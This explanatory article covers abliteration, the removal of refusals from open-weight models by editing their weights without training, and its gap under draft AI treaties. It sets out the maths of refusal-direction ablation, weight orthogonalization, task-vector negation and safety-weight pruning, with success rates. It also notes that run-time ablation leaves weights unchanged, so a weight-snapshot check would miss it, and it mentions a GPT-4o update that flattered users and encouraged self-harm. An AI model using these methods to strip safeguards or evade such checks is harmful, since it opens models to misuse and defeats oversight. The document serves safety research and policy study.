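# Removing an AI model's refusals by editing its weights without training, and what an AI treaty should do about it

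## What safeguards sit in a model's weights, and why exempt some weight changes?

Abliteration is the popular name for removing an AI language model's refusals by editing its weights (or parameters), the stored numbers that determine how a neural network turns input into output. A refusal is a model's trained response of declining a request it classes as harmful. The original technique needs no training run. A short calculation finds a pattern in the model's internal workings that influences refusal, and another permanently removes it from the weights. Some newer variants add search or optimisation. Abliteration works on open-weight models, which anyone can download, run and alter. According to *Abliteration Is Not a Scalpel* (Fafuła, 2026), it is the standard method behind the popular "uncensored" versions of such models.

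Abliteration also raises a legal question, because proposals for an international AI treaty would restrict the training of powerful models, and it is far from clear that abliteration is training. Such a treaty will probably also have to exempt some weight changes for reasons unrelated to refusals. To see how these two points conflict, it helps to know what weights are and how a safeguard (anything meant to stop a model from helping with harm) gets into them.

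### How a model learns, and learns to refuse

A neural network is a long chain of arithmetic. Text goes in as a list of numbers. Each layer of the network multiplies the list by a table of weights, applies a simple function to the result and passes a new list on. For one layer, in simplified form,

$$h = f(Wx),$$

where $x$ is the incoming list, $W$ the table (or matrix) of weights, $f$ the simple function and $h$ the outgoing list. The intermediate lists are the model's activations. They are different for every input and disappear when the calculation ends, while the weights stay in the file. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), in *International AI Safety Report 2026*, describe what the layers come to do in a model that processes images: the first ones pick out edges and basic shapes, and deeper ones combine these into faces or objects.

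Nobody writes the weights by hand. Developers run the network on examples, measure its error with a formula known as a loss function, and nudge every weight in whichever direction reduces the error. The usual method is gradient descent, and one step of it looks like this:

$$\theta \leftarrow \theta - \eta \, \nabla L(\theta).$$

Here $\theta$ is the full set of weights, $L$ is the loss, and $\eta$ is a small step size. The gradient $\nabla L$ gives, for each weight, how fast the loss would rise if that weight increased slightly. A large training run repeats this step thousands or millions of times. *A Six-Dimensional Taxonomy of Post-Training Adaptation Techniques with Applications in AI Governance* (Afdideh, Seoane and Abtahi, 2026) defines training the same way, as the iterative adjustment of parameters to minimise a loss function. Under that definition, changing the weights counts as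 training only if the changes are repeated and serve an objective.

Pre-training is the first and most expensive stage. Bengio and colleagues say it uses billions or trillions of examples, processed over weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. Fine-tuning then trains the existing model further on new data, normally also by gradient descent and at much lower cost. Inference is the use of the finished model, during which the computer reads the weights without changing them.

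Models learn to refuse during fine-tuning. A pre-trained model has learned to continue text of every sort and does not reliably decline anything. Developers can train it on harmful requests paired with replies that decline them, so that the loss falls as the model makes such replies more probable. They can also use reinforcement learning from human feedback, which, as Bengio and colleagues explain, rewards outputs that match human preferences and penalises those that do not. If people consistently prefer a reply that declines to explain how to make a nerve agent, training adjusts the weights to make declining more likely. Both methods adjust the network's existing weights and add no separate refusal component that a developer could lock.

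*A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) surveys the experiments and concludes that safety behaviour from fine-tuning is shallow and cheap to reverse for anyone who has the weights. In one experiment it cites, researchers undid the safety training of Llama 2-Chat 70B, an open-weight model from Meta, with less than \$200 of computing. In another, fine-tuning on harmless data degraded the safeguards. Llama 2 is several generations old, and both experiments used further training, so they provide little direct evidence about editing weights without training. They do suggest that fairly small changes to the weights can undo refusal.

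Abliteration shows that people can remove a trained habit, such as refusal, by calculating a change to a model's weights. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) write in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* that no one can manually adjust a model's weights to give it a particular goal or set of preferences. That seems right for installing goals, but removing one trained habit is a much smaller job.

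### What a downloaded copy leaves behind

When a company runs a model on its own servers, refusal is one of several barriers to misuse. Bengio and colleagues distinguish a model, such as GPT-5, from the system around it, such as ChatGPT, which joins several models to a chat interface, web access and content processing. A system can include classifiers, programs that label text as harmful or harmless. One may check the user's message before it reaches the model, and another may check the reply before the user sees it. The company can also verify who its customers are, watch for patterns of abuse, close accounts and withdraw a model that causes problems.

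All of this works only if users reach the model through the company. *The Safety Gap Toolkit* (2025) points out that access rules cannot apply to a model whose weights are broadly accessible, and that controls on inputs and outputs cannot bind someone who runs the model directly. In *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026), Casper, O'Brien and colleagues say it is valuable for developers to publish their filters alongside the weights, but add that users can trivially switch them off.

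Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel (2025) write in *Beyond the Binary* that open-weight models "come with no undo button". Casper and colleagues compare two OpenAI releases. In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, a closed model, and went back to the previous version after outside evaluators found that the updated model flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. OpenAI also released gpt-oss-120b with open weights, and that model had over 3 million downloads a month when Casper and colleagues wrote. If it had shown a similar fault, OpenAI could have stopped distributing it, but the existing copies would have kept working.

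Z.AI, a Chinese company that releases open models, co-wrote *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) with the safety organisation Concordia AI. Like the critics, the framework accepts that gating access, monitoring use and rolling back a release all depend on control that a developer gives up by releasing a model openly. However, it argues that the largest open-weight models take so much computing power and expertise to run and fine-tune that the risk at the frontier lies mainly with well-resourced actors. Editing without training weakens that argument somewhat, because it reduces the resources needed to alter a large model, though not those needed to run one.

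The only safeguards on a downloaded copy are those its developer built into the weights. These can include a lack of dangerous knowledge as well as a tendency to refuse. Casper and colleagues report that filtering whole scientific domains out of the training data seems to build more durable safeguards, because the model never acquires the knowledge, but that filtering aimed at propensities such as refusal does not have this effect. If the model already has the dangerous knowledge, the main safeguard is refusal, which anyone who has the weights can alter.

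### Why a treaty might look at whether weights change

Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute drafted an agreement that would halt progress towards superintelligence while letting people keep running existing AI models. It would prohibit training runs that use more than $10^{24}$ floating-point operations (FLOP) and require approval and monitoring for those between $10^{22}$ and $10^{24}$ FLOP.

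The same chips can run existing models and train new ones, so Scher and colleagues start their chip monitoring by checking which of the two a chip is doing. If Anyone Builds It's *Article VII*, also a draft treaty, would let inspectors restrict the connections between chips to "distinguish permitted inference from prohibited training". The United Nations brief *verification of frontier ai* (2025) lists the division of computing between training and inference among the things states can verify now or in the near future.

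Weights offer a natural way to tell training from inference, since training changes them and inference does not. *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, 2023) proposes a scheme for monitoring training through these changes. In a large run, each chip holds a share of the weights, which updates after every gradient step. The chip's built-in software would copy its share at random moments and record a hash, a short code that almost certainly only those exact numbers could produce. Inspectors would later ask the owner for training records that account for the recorded weights. Faking these records should be hard, because a share contains millions or billions of values. Even with each value rounded to a single bit, there are far more than $2^{10^6}$ possible combinations, and an unrelated run has essentially no chance of producing the right one. Shavit adds that inspectors might check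 inference in a similar way. If a data centre claims that it only serves a finished model, its snapshots should keep matching that model over time.

A drafter could turn this into law by defining a training run as any process that changes a model's weights. The rule would cover new learning methods because it does not depend on an algorithm's name, and nobody would have to establish what the operator intended. Scher and colleagues apply the same test when they leave prompting out of their list of frontier methods because it changes no parameters, although their definition of a training run also requires optimisation.

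Read literally, though, the rule covers a lot of routine, useful work. Suppose a company wants to put a model with 8 billion weights on a phone. At 16 bits per weight, the file takes up 16 gigabytes, too much for most phones. Rounding every weight to 4 bits shrinks it to about 4 gigabytes. Because 4 bits allow only sixteen values (up to a scaling factor), the rounding changes nearly every weight. A snapshot of the phone version would therefore not match a snapshot of the original, even though the model has had no further training.

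The rounding is a form of quantization, which *Statistical Properties of Training & Generalization* (2026) describes as reducing a model's numerical precision so that it needs less memory bandwidth and runs faster. Pruning removes the weights that are least important by some measure, and *Machine Learning* (2025) lists pruning and quantization as the two most common ways to compress a model. Merging combines the weights of two or more trained models into one, and *All-in-One* (2026) notes that it requires neither training data nor heavy computation.

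A compute threshold alone does not settle which weight changes to exempt. Simple rounding takes a handful of operations per weight, or well under $10^{12}$ FLOP for 8 billion weights. That is at least ten billion times less than the level at which monitoring would begin under Scher and colleagues' draft. But if an inspector's instrument detects only that the weights have changed, somebody still has to decide which changes the inspector may disregard. The threshold also does not separate harmless edits from harmful ones. Afdideh and colleagues cite the researchers Hacker and Holweg, who object that a compute-based test in the European Union's guidelines may miss techniques that alter a model's behaviour substantially with negligible computing.

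A treaty that promises to keep existing AI in use would partly break that promise if it made every firm that shrinks a model for a phone declare a training run. It would also overwhelm inspectors with reports about compression. Drafters therefore have good reason to include a non-learning exemption, which leaves weight changes made without learning outside the rules on training.

An exemption for weight changes that involve no learning is better than one that lists quantization and pruning by name, because such names can also cover training. Developers can quantize a finished model by rounding its weights, but they can also train a model to cope with low precision, and both are called quantization. Distillation, another way to get a smaller model, trains a small network to imitate a large one. An exemption for "compression" would allow both kinds of training. An exemption for changes without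 learning allows rounding but not training, as the drafter intended.

### Two operators

Suppose two operators download the same open-weight model. The first rounds the weights to 4 bits, checks that the model still refuses the requests it refused before, and puts it in a phone app. The second runs the model on harmful and harmless requests to find the refusal direction, which is the direction along which the average activations on the two sets differ. The second operator then edits the weight matrices so that their outputs have no component along that direction, and publishes the edited model.

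Neither operator has computed a gradient or repeatedly adjusted anything to minimise a loss, so neither has trained a model by Afdideh and colleagues' definition. Both have also used far less than $10^{22}$ FLOP. Both have changed the model's weights, and the first operator has probably changed more of them. The exemption for weight changes without learning was written with the phone app in mind, but it also covers the second operator's model, which now helps with requests that the original refused.

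## How does removing one direction stop a model refusing?

The second operator's method comes from *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (Arditi, Obeso and colleagues, 2024), a paper posted in June 2024 and presented at the NeurIPS machine-learning conference later that year. In each of 13 open-weight chat models, the researchers found one direction in the model's activations that strongly influenced refusal. Removing it mostly stopped the models from refusing harmful requests, and adding it made them refuse harmless ones.

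The team was studying how models refuse, not trying to build an attack. According to its April 2024 preview post, *Refusal in LLMs is mediated by a single direction*, it first looked for a "refusal circuit", the components of the network that together produce a refusal. It found only rough outlines of one, so it turned to patterns in the activations as a whole. Other researchers had already extracted directions for various concepts by comparing average activations, and had used them to push models towards or away from a behaviour. The post mentions one earlier attempt to do this with refusal, which changed the models' answers to multiple-choice questions but did not stop them refusing in free text.

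### A running total that every layer adds to

Current chat models are transformers, and a layer in a transformer does not replace the list of numbers it receives. It adds its own output to a running total, which Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, call the residual stream. The network keeps one such total for every token (a word or piece of a word) in the text. If $e$ is the token's starting list and $c_1, \dots, c_L$ are the contributions of the layers, the total at the end is

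$$x = e + c_1 + c_2 + \dots + c_L.$$

A layer reads from the stream by multiplying its current contents by a weight matrix. From the result, the layer computes a list of numbers $t$, then writes to the stream by adding $Wt$, where $W$ is the layer's output matrix. Elhage and colleagues point out that the stream does no processing of its own. Whatever one layer adds stays in the stream for all later layers to read, unless one of them cancels it.

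The stream holds hundreds of numbers per token in a small model and can hold tens of thousands in a large one. You can picture these numbers as the coordinates of an arrow in a space with that many dimensions. A direction in this space is a pattern across all the numbers, so it usually involves each of them a little rather than belonging to a single neuron.

To find the refusal direction, Arditi and colleagues ran each model on a set of harmful requests and a set of harmless ones, and averaged the activations for each set. Individual requests differ in topic, length and wording, but most of this variation cancels out in an average. They then subtracted one average from the other and scaled the result to length 1:

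$$d = \mu_{\text{harmful}} - \mu_{\text{harmless}}, \qquad r = \frac{d}{\lVert d \rVert}.$$

An imaginary model's stream has only two numbers, which average $(4, 5)$ on harmful requests and $(1, 1)$ on harmless ones. The difference is $d = (3, 4)$. Its length is $\sqrt{3^2 + 4^2} = 5$, and dividing $d$ by that length gives $r = (0.6, 0.8)$.

This calculation alone doesn't show what causes refusals. The two sets of requests may differ in tone or vocabulary as well as in harmfulness, and any systematic difference between them ends up in $d$. To test whether refusals depend on $r$, the researchers had to change the activations and see how the model responded.

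### Subtracting the component

Refusal-direction ablation removes the part of an activation that lies along $r$ and leaves the rest alone. For a unit vector $r$, the operation is the projection

$$x' = x - r(r^\top x).$$

Multiplying the matching entries of $r$ and $x$ and adding the products gives $r^\top x$, which measures how far $x$ extends along $r$. Multiplying $r$ by this number gives the component to subtract from $x$.

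Suppose the two-number model produces the activation $x = (3, 1)$. Then

$$r^\top x = 0.6 \times 3 + 0.8 \times 1 = 2.6,$$

and the component along $r$ is $2.6 \times (0.6, 0.8) = (1.56, 2.08)$. Subtracting it gives

$$x' = (3, 1) - (1.56, 2.08) = (1.44, -1.08).$$

The new activation has no component along $r$, because $0.6 \times 1.44 + 0.8 \times (-1.08) = 0.864 - 0.864 = 0$. Applying the projection again would therefore change nothing.

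This affects refusal because later layers take their input from the stream. Weights in a later layer that respond to the direction $r$ receive a signal of 2.6 from the original activation and 0 from the ablated one. The subtraction doesn't change those weights, but it removes the input that would have led to a refusal. Signals in directions at right angles to $r$ are unchanged. In the example only one dimension is left, but a stream of 4,096 numbers would keep 4,095 dimensions, which helps to explain how a model can stop refusing and still write sensible answers.

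Setting the component to zero is a cruder step than it looks. Marshall, Scherlis and Belrose (2024), in *Refusal in LLMs is an Affine Function*, object that zero has no special standing as a neutral value, because typical activations often lie far from the origin. The two-number model has the same problem. Its harmless requests average $(1, 1)$, which has a component of $0.6 + 0.8 = 1.4$ along $r$, so ablation pushes the activation below the level of an ordinary harmless request. Marshall and colleagues propose adding the harmless average back in:

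$$x' = x - r(r^\top x) + r(r^\top \mu_{\text{harmless}}).$$

For $x = (3, 1)$ this gives $(2.28, 0.04)$, whose component along $r$ is the harmless average of 1.4. In one recurrent model, which has a different architecture from a transformer, plain ablation produced gibberish, while the corrected version produced coherent text. Plain ablation worked on the transformers that Arditi and colleagues tested, so omitting the correction evidently did little damage there, but the formula doesn't guarantee this for other models.

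### Writing the subtraction into the weights

An operator can carry out ablation while the model runs, with a small piece of software that projects the activations at every layer. Arditi and colleagues also found a permanent form, weight orthogonalization. Each layer writes $Wt$ to the stream, and ablation would remove the component of $Wt$ along $r$:

$$Wt - r(r^\top Wt) = \left(W - r(r^\top W)\right)t.$$

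The bracket on the right does not depend on $t$, and therefore does not depend on the user's request. An operator can calculate it once and store it in place of the original matrix:

$$W' = W - r(r^\top W).$$

In the two-number model, suppose a layer's output matrix has the columns $(3, 1)$ and $(1, 2)$. The formula applies the same projection to each column, so that

$$W = \begin{pmatrix} 3 & 1 \\ 1 & 2 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad W' = \begin{pmatrix} 1.44 & -0.32 \\ -1.08 & 0.24 \end{pmatrix}.$$

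Every output of $W'$ is a weighted sum of its two columns. Neither column has a component along $r$, so no output does either.

The operator makes this change to every matrix that writes to the stream, and does the same to the starting lists $e$ and any constants that the layers add. The edited model then behaves like the original with run-time ablation, apart from small rounding differences. Both versions start from the same projected list, so the first layer receives the same numbers and calculates the same $t$. Run-time ablation removes the component along $r$ from $Wt$ before the next layer receives it, while $W't$ never contains that component. The second layer therefore receives the same stream in both versions, and so does every layer after it. Arditi and colleagues give this proof in an appendix and treat the two forms as equivalent.

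The argument assumes that the output of $W'$ is added directly to the stream, which isn't true in some newer models. Young (2026), in *Is Abliteration Getting Harder?*, notes that part of the ablated direction gets through when a model normalises a layer's output before adding it to the stream. Normalisation usually includes multiplying each number in the list by its own learned factor. If those factors were 1 and 2 in the example, the clean output $(1.44, -1.08)$ would become $(1.44, -2.16)$, which has a component of $-0.864$ along $r$. Ablating the stream itself while the model runs avoids this problem, so the two forms are only approximately equivalent for such models.

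### A small change that touches nearly every number

The change to each matrix has a very simple structure. Writing $a = W^\top r$,

$$W' - W = -\,r a^\top,$$

which is a column of numbers multiplied by a row of numbers. In the example,

$$W' - W = -\begin{pmatrix} 1.56 & 1.32 \\ 2.08 & 1.76 \end{pmatrix},$$

and both columns of the result are multiples of $(0.6, 0.8)$. Mathematicians call such a matrix rank one, because all its columns lie along a single line. A change to a large matrix could in principle have a rank in the thousands.

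A matrix with 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns contains about 16.8 million weights. The edit changes almost all of them, each by the product of one entry from $r$ and one from $a$. These two lists of 4,096 numbers fully describe the change, and $r$ is the same for every matrix. Whether the edit is large therefore depends on how it is measured. A rule based on how many weights have changed would treat it much like rounding all the weights so the model fits on a phone, although an inspector who had both the original and the changed model might be able to distinguish the edit from rounding by its regular pattern.

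The arithmetic also takes little compute. The formula needs about four operations for each weight, or at most $2.8 \times 10^{11}$ FLOP for a model with 70 billion weights. Finding the averages takes more, because the operator has to run the model, which requires roughly two operations per weight for each token. Even a million tokens of example requests would bring the total to only about $1.4 \times 10^{17}$ FLOP, about one 70,000th of the level at which Scher and colleagues' draft treaty would start monitoring. Arditi and colleagues describe the edit as simpler and more efficient than fine-tuning. It also needs no examples of harmful answers, which are normally needed to fine-tune a model to comply.

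### The same behaviour with the original weights

Since the two forms are equivalent, an operator can stop a model refusing without changing any stored weights. The weights on disk and in the chip's memory stay identical to those the developer published, and only the activations differ. A check that compares weights, such as the snapshots Shavit proposes, would therefore show a match with the original model.

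*Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?* (2025) calls the two forms "mathematically identical in effect" but treats them as different threats. Run-time ablation works only where somebody controls the software that runs the model and has set up the extra step. A permanent edit is saved in the model's file, so anyone who downloads the file gets a model with weakened refusals and can run it with standard software, perhaps without knowing how the editor made it. This is a practical reason to worry more about the permanent form.

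A treaty that defines training by changes to the weights would therefore cover an operator who saves the edited matrices, but not one who gets the same replies by subtracting the same component during each calculation. Deleting the non-learning exemption would not help, because it exempts only certain weight changes and the second operator makes none. If the drafters are concerned about the loss of the safeguard, a rule about weights can address edited files that people share, but not every way an operator might bypass the safeguard while using the original file.

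### What happened in 13 models

The 13 models came from five families (Gemma, Llama 2, Llama 3, Qwen and Yi) and ranged from 1.8 billion to 72 billion parameters. Arditi and colleagues tested both removing the direction and adding it.

To test whether removing the direction would prevent refusal, the researchers gave each model 100 harmful requests, with and without ablation. They checked whether each reply contained a stock phrase of refusal, such as an apology, and whether a separate language model, used as a classifier, labelled it unsafe. The second check matters because a model could drop the apology and still avoid the question, and the first check alone would count that as success. The unmodified models refused nearly all of the requests. With the direction ablated, refusals fell sharply and unsafe replies became common.

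For the opposite test, they gave the models harmless requests and added the difference $d$ to the stream, which raises the activation by about the average gap between harmless and harmful requests. The models began to refuse requests that no safety training would have targeted. In an example from the preview post, Gemma 7B declined to list five books on machine learning, saying this would be "unethical and potentially harmful". The post calls this result unsurprising, since earlier work had already increased refusals by adding a harmfulness direction. It is still useful evidence that ablation did not stop refusals simply by damaging the models, because damage would not explain why adding the same direction makes them refuse.

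The team also tested the permanent edit on 159 requests from HarmBench, a public benchmark of harmful requests. The attack success rate is the share of requests for which a classifier judges that the model produced the harmful content. The results depended heavily on the system prompt, a block of instructions that whoever runs a model can place ahead of the conversation. The edited Llama 2 7B had a success rate of 22.6% with its default system prompt and 79.9% without one. Qwen 14B's rate was higher with the default prompt (84.3%) than without it (74.8%).

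The wording of the prompts probably accounts for much of this. Llama 2's default prompt contains lengthy instructions to avoid harmful and unethical content, while Qwen's only describes the model as a helpful assistant. The edit weakens the model's trained tendency to refuse but leaves it able to follow instructions, including instructions to be safe. So 22.6% is roughly what to expect if a company unknowingly deployed an edited Llama 2 with its default prompt. For deliberate misuse, the relevant figure is 79.9%, because anyone who runs the weights can leave out the system prompt.

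To see what else the edit changes, Arditi and colleagues compared the original and edited models on standard tests, including MMLU (exam questions across many subjects), ARC (school science) and GSM8K (arithmetic word problems). Scores mostly stayed within the margin of error, except for Qwen 7B and Yi 34B. On TruthfulQA, which tests whether a model repeats common falsehoods, the edited models consistently scored lower, typically by a few percentage points. The researchers suggest that this is because its questions cover misinformation, stereotypes and conspiracy theories, which are close to the topics models refuse to discuss. That is plausible, and it means the edit also affects some answers that are not refusals. The tests do not measure how useful the harmful answers are.

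These results are for models released in 2023 and 2024. Arditi and colleagues warned that the finding might not hold for models they had not tested, especially larger or future ones. They also thought that their method of extracting the direction was probably not the best available, and that each of their measures of a model's coherence had flaws. The paper is strong evidence that such a direction existed in a broad range of chat models of its time, but it doesn't show how well the edit works on current models. Young compared older and newer releases and found that removing refusals had become harder in some cases but not in others.

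### What "mediated by a single direction" means

"Mediated" is a causal claim. Harmful requests move the activations along $r$, and this movement contributes to the refusal. Blocking the movement therefore usually prevents a refusal, and producing it artificially usually causes one. Arditi and colleagues found further support in adversarial suffixes, which are strings of text that get a model to comply when added to a harmful request. In the model they examined, the suffix suppressed the same direction without directly changing the weights or activations. This is only a hint, because they studied one suffix in one model.

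"Single" means that one direction was enough for each model they tested. The direction differs between models, so an operator has to calculate it for each one. Other directions can also affect refusal. *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models* (2025) found sets of directions that control refusal, spanning up to five dimensions, and *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) found distinct directions for different kinds of refusal, though these had similar effects when used to steer a model.

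The name "refusal direction" is also a label of convenience. The preview post says that the direction might represent harm or danger, or something with no human interpretation at all. *Minionese* (2026), a study of safety across languages, reports that Zhao and colleagues extracted separate directions for harmfulness and for refusal in 2025. They found that some attacks suppress a model's refusals while its activations still mark the request as harmful. A model that complies may therefore still represent a request for a nerve agent differently from a request for a recipe.

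Arditi and colleagues also found the refusal direction in base models, which have been pre-trained but not safety-trained. This suggests that safety training does not have to create the direction, because pre-training on ordinary text already gives the model some way to separate harmful requests from harmless ones. Safety training then seems to attach refusal to it. If so, this helps explain why such a small edit can undo so much training.

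Later research has clarified some of the steps between the direction and the words of a refusal. In *What Drives Representation Steering?*, Cheng, Wiegreffe and Manocha (2026) studied three newer but small models, Gemma 2 2B, Llama 3.2 3B and Qwen 3 8B. They steered the models by adding or subtracting a refusal vector, a technique closely related to ablation, and traced the effects through the layers that followed. About a tenth of the connections between components were enough to recover 85% of the effect. They also examined attention, the mechanism by which a transformer moves information between tokens. An attention head calculates scores that determine which earlier tokens it draws on, and separately calculates what it copies from them. When they froze all the scores at their original values, steering lost only 8.83% of its effectiveness. The vector therefore works mainly by changing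 what the heads copy, and hardly at all by changing which tokens they draw on. The experiments trace only what happens after the vector is applied, so they don't show how a model computes the direction from the text of a request.

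## Which other edits change safety behaviour without training?

Refusal-direction ablation starts from a pattern in a model's activations. Other edits start from the difference between two models, or from a measurement of which weights matter most for a behaviour. Some of these edits weaken refusal and others strengthen it, sometimes depending only on whether the same change is added or subtracted.

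### Adding and subtracting what a model learned

Fine-tuning shifts each of a model's weights a little. In 2022 Gabriel Ilharco and colleagues proposed treating the full list of shifts as something people could reuse, and called it a task vector:

$$\tau = \theta_{\text{after}} - \theta_{\text{before}}.$$

Adding the vector to a model passes on what the fine-tuning taught. Subtracting it, an operation called negation, suppresses the behaviour instead:

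$$\theta_{\text{new}} = \theta + \lambda\tau \qquad \text{or} \qquad \theta_{\text{new}} = \theta - \lambda\tau.$$

The number $\lambda$ sets the strength of the edit. Adding several vectors at once can make a single model better at several tasks.

Ilharco and colleagues tested negation on toxic language. They fine-tuned GPT-2 Large, an early language model from OpenAI, on toxic online comments and then subtracted the resulting vector from the original model. The share of toxic outputs fell from 4.8% to 0.8%. Perplexity, which measures how badly a model predicts ordinary text, rose only from 16.4 to 16.9. Researchers have since used negation against untruthfulness, social bias and hallucination, according to *Task Vector Bases* (2025).

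Now take a single weight that was 0.20 before safety training and 0.26 after it. Its entry in the task vector is 0.06, and subtracting the whole vector from the safety-trained model gives

$$0.26 - 0.06 = 0.20.$$

The same thing happens at every other weight, so full negation returns the earlier model. *A Theoretical Framework for LLM Fine-tuning Using Early Stopping for Non-random Initialization* (2026) defines negation as the fine-tuned weights minus the task vector. An operator who already has both models gains nothing from this calculation, because its result is the earlier model.

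In the toxicity experiment, the researchers instead subtracted the vector from the original model. If fine-tuning on toxic comments had moved a weight from 0.20 to 0.26, the subtraction would give $0.20 - 0.06 = 0.14$, a value that neither model had. If the method works, the new model is less toxic than the original.

Going back to the earlier model is also a poor way to get a useful model without refusals. Bhardwaj, Do and Poria (2024) point out in *Language Models are Homer Simpson!* that common alignment methods train a model to be helpful and harmless at the same time, so the difference between the earlier and later versions contains both. In Han and Takahashi's tests for *Safety Direction Adapter* (2026), the pre-trained version of Llama 3.2 1B scored 17.5 points lower on safety than the chat version, but also 13.5 points lower on knowledge and reasoning.

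Subtracting the vector needs no data and only a couple of operations per weight. However, getting the vector required training, because someone first had to fine-tune a model.

### How cleanly does subtraction work?

A task vector contains everything that changed during fine-tuning, including changes unrelated to the target behaviour. *Decomposing Task Vectors for Refined Model Editing* (2025) found that this was a problem for Llama 2 7B, a much larger model than GPT-2 Large. Plain negation did not reduce toxicity effectively and damaged the model, because the toxic vector shared components with the vectors for unrelated tasks. Removing from the toxic vector what it had in common with vectors from seven other fine-tuned models, then subtracting only the remainder, reduced toxicity while preserving accuracy on reasoning and general knowledge. The original result therefore doesn't automatically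 carry over to larger models, but a more careful version of the method can still work.

Results from other kinds of model suggest that negation is more targeted than random damage. *Suppression Sticks, Locality Is Fragile* (2026) tested it on models that control robots. Subtracting the vector for one task cut the success rate on that task to 0%, while a control task stayed at 100%. Adding the same vector left success at 50% on the target task and 90% on the control task. A random change of equal size reduced success on the target task by only about a quarter. Combining vectors had less predictable effects. The sum of two task vectors almost completely disabled the robot, but their average, a smaller change in the same direction, did little harm.

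The strength of the edit also affects how selective it is. *Platonic Task Arithmetic* (2026) transferred negation between different image models, using a formula to convert a change in one model into a change for another. At full strength, the edit lowered accuracy by 35.2 percentage points on the target task and by 4.5 and 6.7 points on two control tests. At half strength, it lowered accuracy by 23.0 points on the target task and by only 1.0 and 1.7 on the control tests. Beyond full strength, accuracy fell on all the tests together, so the edit was no longer selective. The experiment also shows that the two models need not be closely related, at least for image recognition.

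*Model Merging in the Era of Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, explains why adding vectors to a model's weights calls for caution. A network's behaviour is a highly non-linear function of its weights, so the sum of two changes can have effects that neither change has alone.

### Weights that matter for safety

An operator with only one model can look for the parts of it that support refusal. Wei, Huang and colleagues did this for the 7-billion and 13-billion-parameter versions of Llama 2 Chat in *Assessing the Brittleness of Safety Alignment via Pruning and Low-Rank Modifications* (2024). They scored each weight's importance twice, once for declining harmful requests and once for following ordinary instructions. They then set to zero the weights that mattered for declining harmful requests but not for following ordinary instructions.

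Removing fewer than 3% of the weights raised the attack success rate, here the share of harmful requests that the model did not refuse, from 0 to over 90%. Average accuracy on six standard tests stayed above 50%, compared with 58% for the original 7B model. Wei and colleagues describe this loss of accuracy as mild, but it can be larger than the losses that Arditi and colleagues mostly saw after ablation.

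Any matrix is a sum of rank-one matrices, and a weight matrix in Llama 2 7B can have up to 4,096 of them. Removing fewer than 100, or about 2.5%, had a similar effect on refusal to removing individual weights, and in one case accuracy remained at 58%.

Separating safety from ordinary use was essential. Removing the weights with the highest safety scores without this separation stopped the model from refusing, but its accuracy dropped to about 35%. Removing only the most important rank reduced accuracy to 38%. This makes sense, because a model has to understand a request for help with fraud before it can decline it, and it uses much of the same machinery to understand any other request. Refusal-direction ablation also makes a rank-one change to each matrix, but it mostly preserves test scores. The effect of an edit therefore depends much more on which components it removes than on how many.

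The experiment shows that removing this 3% of the weights is enough to stop most refusals, but not that safety depends only on them. If it did, freezing the same weights during fine-tuning should protect it. Wei and colleagues froze increasing shares of the weights, starting with the most safety-critical, and then fine-tuned the model on 100 harmless examples. The attack success rate was 94% with nothing frozen and still 89% with about two-thirds of the weights frozen. They suggest that fine-tuning creates new routes around the original mechanism.

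Later research supports part of the finding. *Localizing Safety Alignment* (2026) compared two safety-trained models of 7 to 8 billion parameters with their counterparts without safety training, by transplanting blocks of layers between the models in each pair. The same region in the middle of the network was important for refusal in both pairs. But the effect of transplanting one block depended on which others were transplanted with it, and two pairs of similar size are limited evidence about other models.

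*Safety Subspaces are Not Linearly Distinct* (Ponkshe, Shah and colleagues, 2025) reaches a more sceptical conclusion from five Llama and Qwen models. The researchers identified the directions in which safety training had changed the weights most, and tested whether these directions were specific to safety. In one experiment, they fine-tuned models on a mixture of 80% mathematics and 20% harmful material, then removed the part of the resulting weight change that lay along those directions. Harmfulness fell, but so did mathematical ability. Removing random directions reduced harmfulness at a similar rate and damaged mathematical ability less. They found no set of directions that captured safety alone.

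These results conflict less than they seem to. Ponkshe and colleagues tested the largest changes that safety training had made, and Wei and colleagues also caused serious damage when they removed whatever scored highest for safety. Their edit was selective only after they excluded everything that ordinary tasks used. So safety and general ability seem to share much of the network, but an operator may still be able to remove a small part that serves safety without ruining the rest. Nobody has shown that this part is always as small as it was in Llama 2.

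### Using the same methods to strengthen safety

Measurements of this kind can also guide edits that make a model safer. When Wei and colleagues removed the weights that mattered least for safety, the model became slightly more resistant to some attacks. *From Detection to Refusal* (2026) permanently scaled existing components that detect harmful requests or produce refusals. The edited models were safer than the originals even when the researchers generated new attacks specifically against them.

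*Multilingual Safety Alignment Via Sparse Weight Editing* (2026) addresses models that refuse harmful requests in English but not in languages with less training data. It uses a formula to directly calculate a weight change that brings the activations for harmful requests in those languages closer to the ones that produce refusals in English. The edit changes only safety-related weights, and the formula includes a term to protect ordinary behaviour. The review *LLM Safety Alignment in Low-Resource Languages* (2026) reports that the researchers tested the edit in eight languages on two model families.

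Task vectors can repair safety as well. Developers often fine-tune a chat model for a language or a specialised task, which can weaken its refusals. Bhardwaj and colleagues proposed restoring them with a safety vector:

$$\delta_{\text{safe}} = \theta_{\text{aligned}} - \theta_{\text{unaligned}}, \qquad \theta_{\text{repaired}} = \theta_{\text{fine-tuned}} + \gamma\,\delta_{\text{safe}}.$$

The number $\gamma$ sets how much of the vector to add. The unaligned model is a version of Llama 2 7B Chat deliberately fine-tuned to answer harmful questions. The pre-trained version was not used because that would have mixed safety with helpfulness. The safety vector therefore also comes from training, and producing it involves making an unsafe model first.

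They then fine-tuned the original chat model for five tasks: following instructions in Chinese, Hindi and English, writing code and solving mathematics problems. On three sets of harmful questions, updating all the model's weights raised the average share of harmful replies to 9.2%, and adding the safety vector reduced it to 1.5%. When they instead trained only a small set of additional weights, which takes less computing power, the vector reduced the share from 18.6% to 5.1%. Adding the vector lowered task performance by an average of 0.47% in the first case and 2.41% in the second. These results are encouraging, but the test was fairly narrow because the team tried only a 7B model and used GPT-4 to judge the replies.

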